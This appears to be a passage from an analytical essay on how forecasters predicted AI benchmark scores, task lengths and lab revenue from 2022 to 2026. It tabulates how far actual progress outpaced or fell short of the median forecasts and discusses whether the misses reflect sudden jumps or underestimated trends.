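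The contest's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, but this explains only part of the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

The next year's forecasts were much better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The community's median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was too high this time, at 76.3 percent compared with a result of 69.6 percent.

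Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) scored 421 people on their forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030.

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests a way to compare all these errors, because in it steady growth in capability raises the log-odds of success at a steady rate, whether a benchmark's scores are low or high. The last column of the table divides the actual gain in log-odds by the predicted gain, so 1 means the forecast was right and 2 means progress was twice as fast as predicted.

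| Benchmark and date | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 3.9 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 68% | 1.9 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | 76.3% | 69.6% | 0.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
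| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems), end of 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |

OpenAI's o3 raised the last two starting scores around the time the survey opened, and some forecasters based their forecasts on older figures. Flaws in the benchmark may also partly explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, since a 2026 audit found that many of the problems models kept failing had tests that rejected correct solutions.

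Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have also underestimated progress. In late 2025, their median forecast for AI's success rate on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, when earlier models had together solved 3. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate was only about 14 percent could occasionally score that well, so the forecast, though still wrong, may have been less wrong than the five-year gap suggests.

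Some forecasts have been too high, especially about effects outside the laboratory. The median participant in Epoch AI's survey expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. Company leaders' forecasts of AGI are harder to score. Amodei said AGI "could come as early as 2026", which a later arrival wouldn't contradict. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that technology executives keep moving their dates so that the breakthrough is always the same number of years away.

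### Missed jumps or underestimated trends

The 2022 MATH result is the best candidate for a jump that forecasters missed. In log-odds, the record score rose by 2.6 in the ten months after the contest began but by only 0.8 in the following year, which looks like a one-time gain. But the benchmark was new in 2021, so there was no earlier trend to compare the gain with. Large first-year gains on new benchmarks had also happened before, as when the best score on LAMBADA, a language test, rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year.

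Commenters on Steinhardt's results suggested two explanations for the jump. One was that the only scores available in 2021 came from models that did not write out their reasoning or take the most common of several answers. Both techniques spread soon afterwards, and they added to the existing paradigm without replacing it. The other was that a model can suddenly solve many kinds of problem once its reliability at basic algebra passes a threshold. Either way, the jump was mostly in one skill, and the broader capabilities index shows no comparable break in 2022.

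Forecasters probably failed to predict the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 because they missed a change in method. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Critics discount the superforecasters' 2022 predictions because, among other reasons, they came before ChatGPT and the same people badly misjudged the growth of compute. Compute is a measurable input, so that error suggests they underestimated a trend. Reasoning training is more likely to have been a real surprise, since the first models trained this way appeared only in 2024.

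Most of the other errors look like underestimated trends, and the clearest case comes from the 2026 panel. When that survey opened on April 20, the longest software tasks a model could complete with 80 percent success took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. METR found the same average rate for 2019 to 2025, measured at 50 percent success. If task length instead doubled every 131 days, the more recent rate METR found, it would reach nearly 6 hours by the end of the year. METR's May 8 update put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, so a model had nearly reached the year-end forecast before the survey closed.

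The experts' longer forecast was even more conservative, with the median expert giving an even chance of 8-hour tasks by 2030. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 requires one doubling every 29 to 39 months, so the experts in effect predicted that progress would soon become at least four times slower. They may have had good reasons, such as limits on compute, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent. But no slowdown of that size had appeared in the data. Superforecasters, whose median for 8-hour tasks was 2028, expected a milder slowdown.

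Forecasters made a similar error on revenue. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Even with the correct one, projecting growth of two to three times a year would have given at most about $19 billion, which is still too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

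These errors do not necessarily mean that the panel's AGI date of 2050 is too late. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can correctly forecast rapid benchmark gains and still think the benchmarks leave out abilities that AGI needs.
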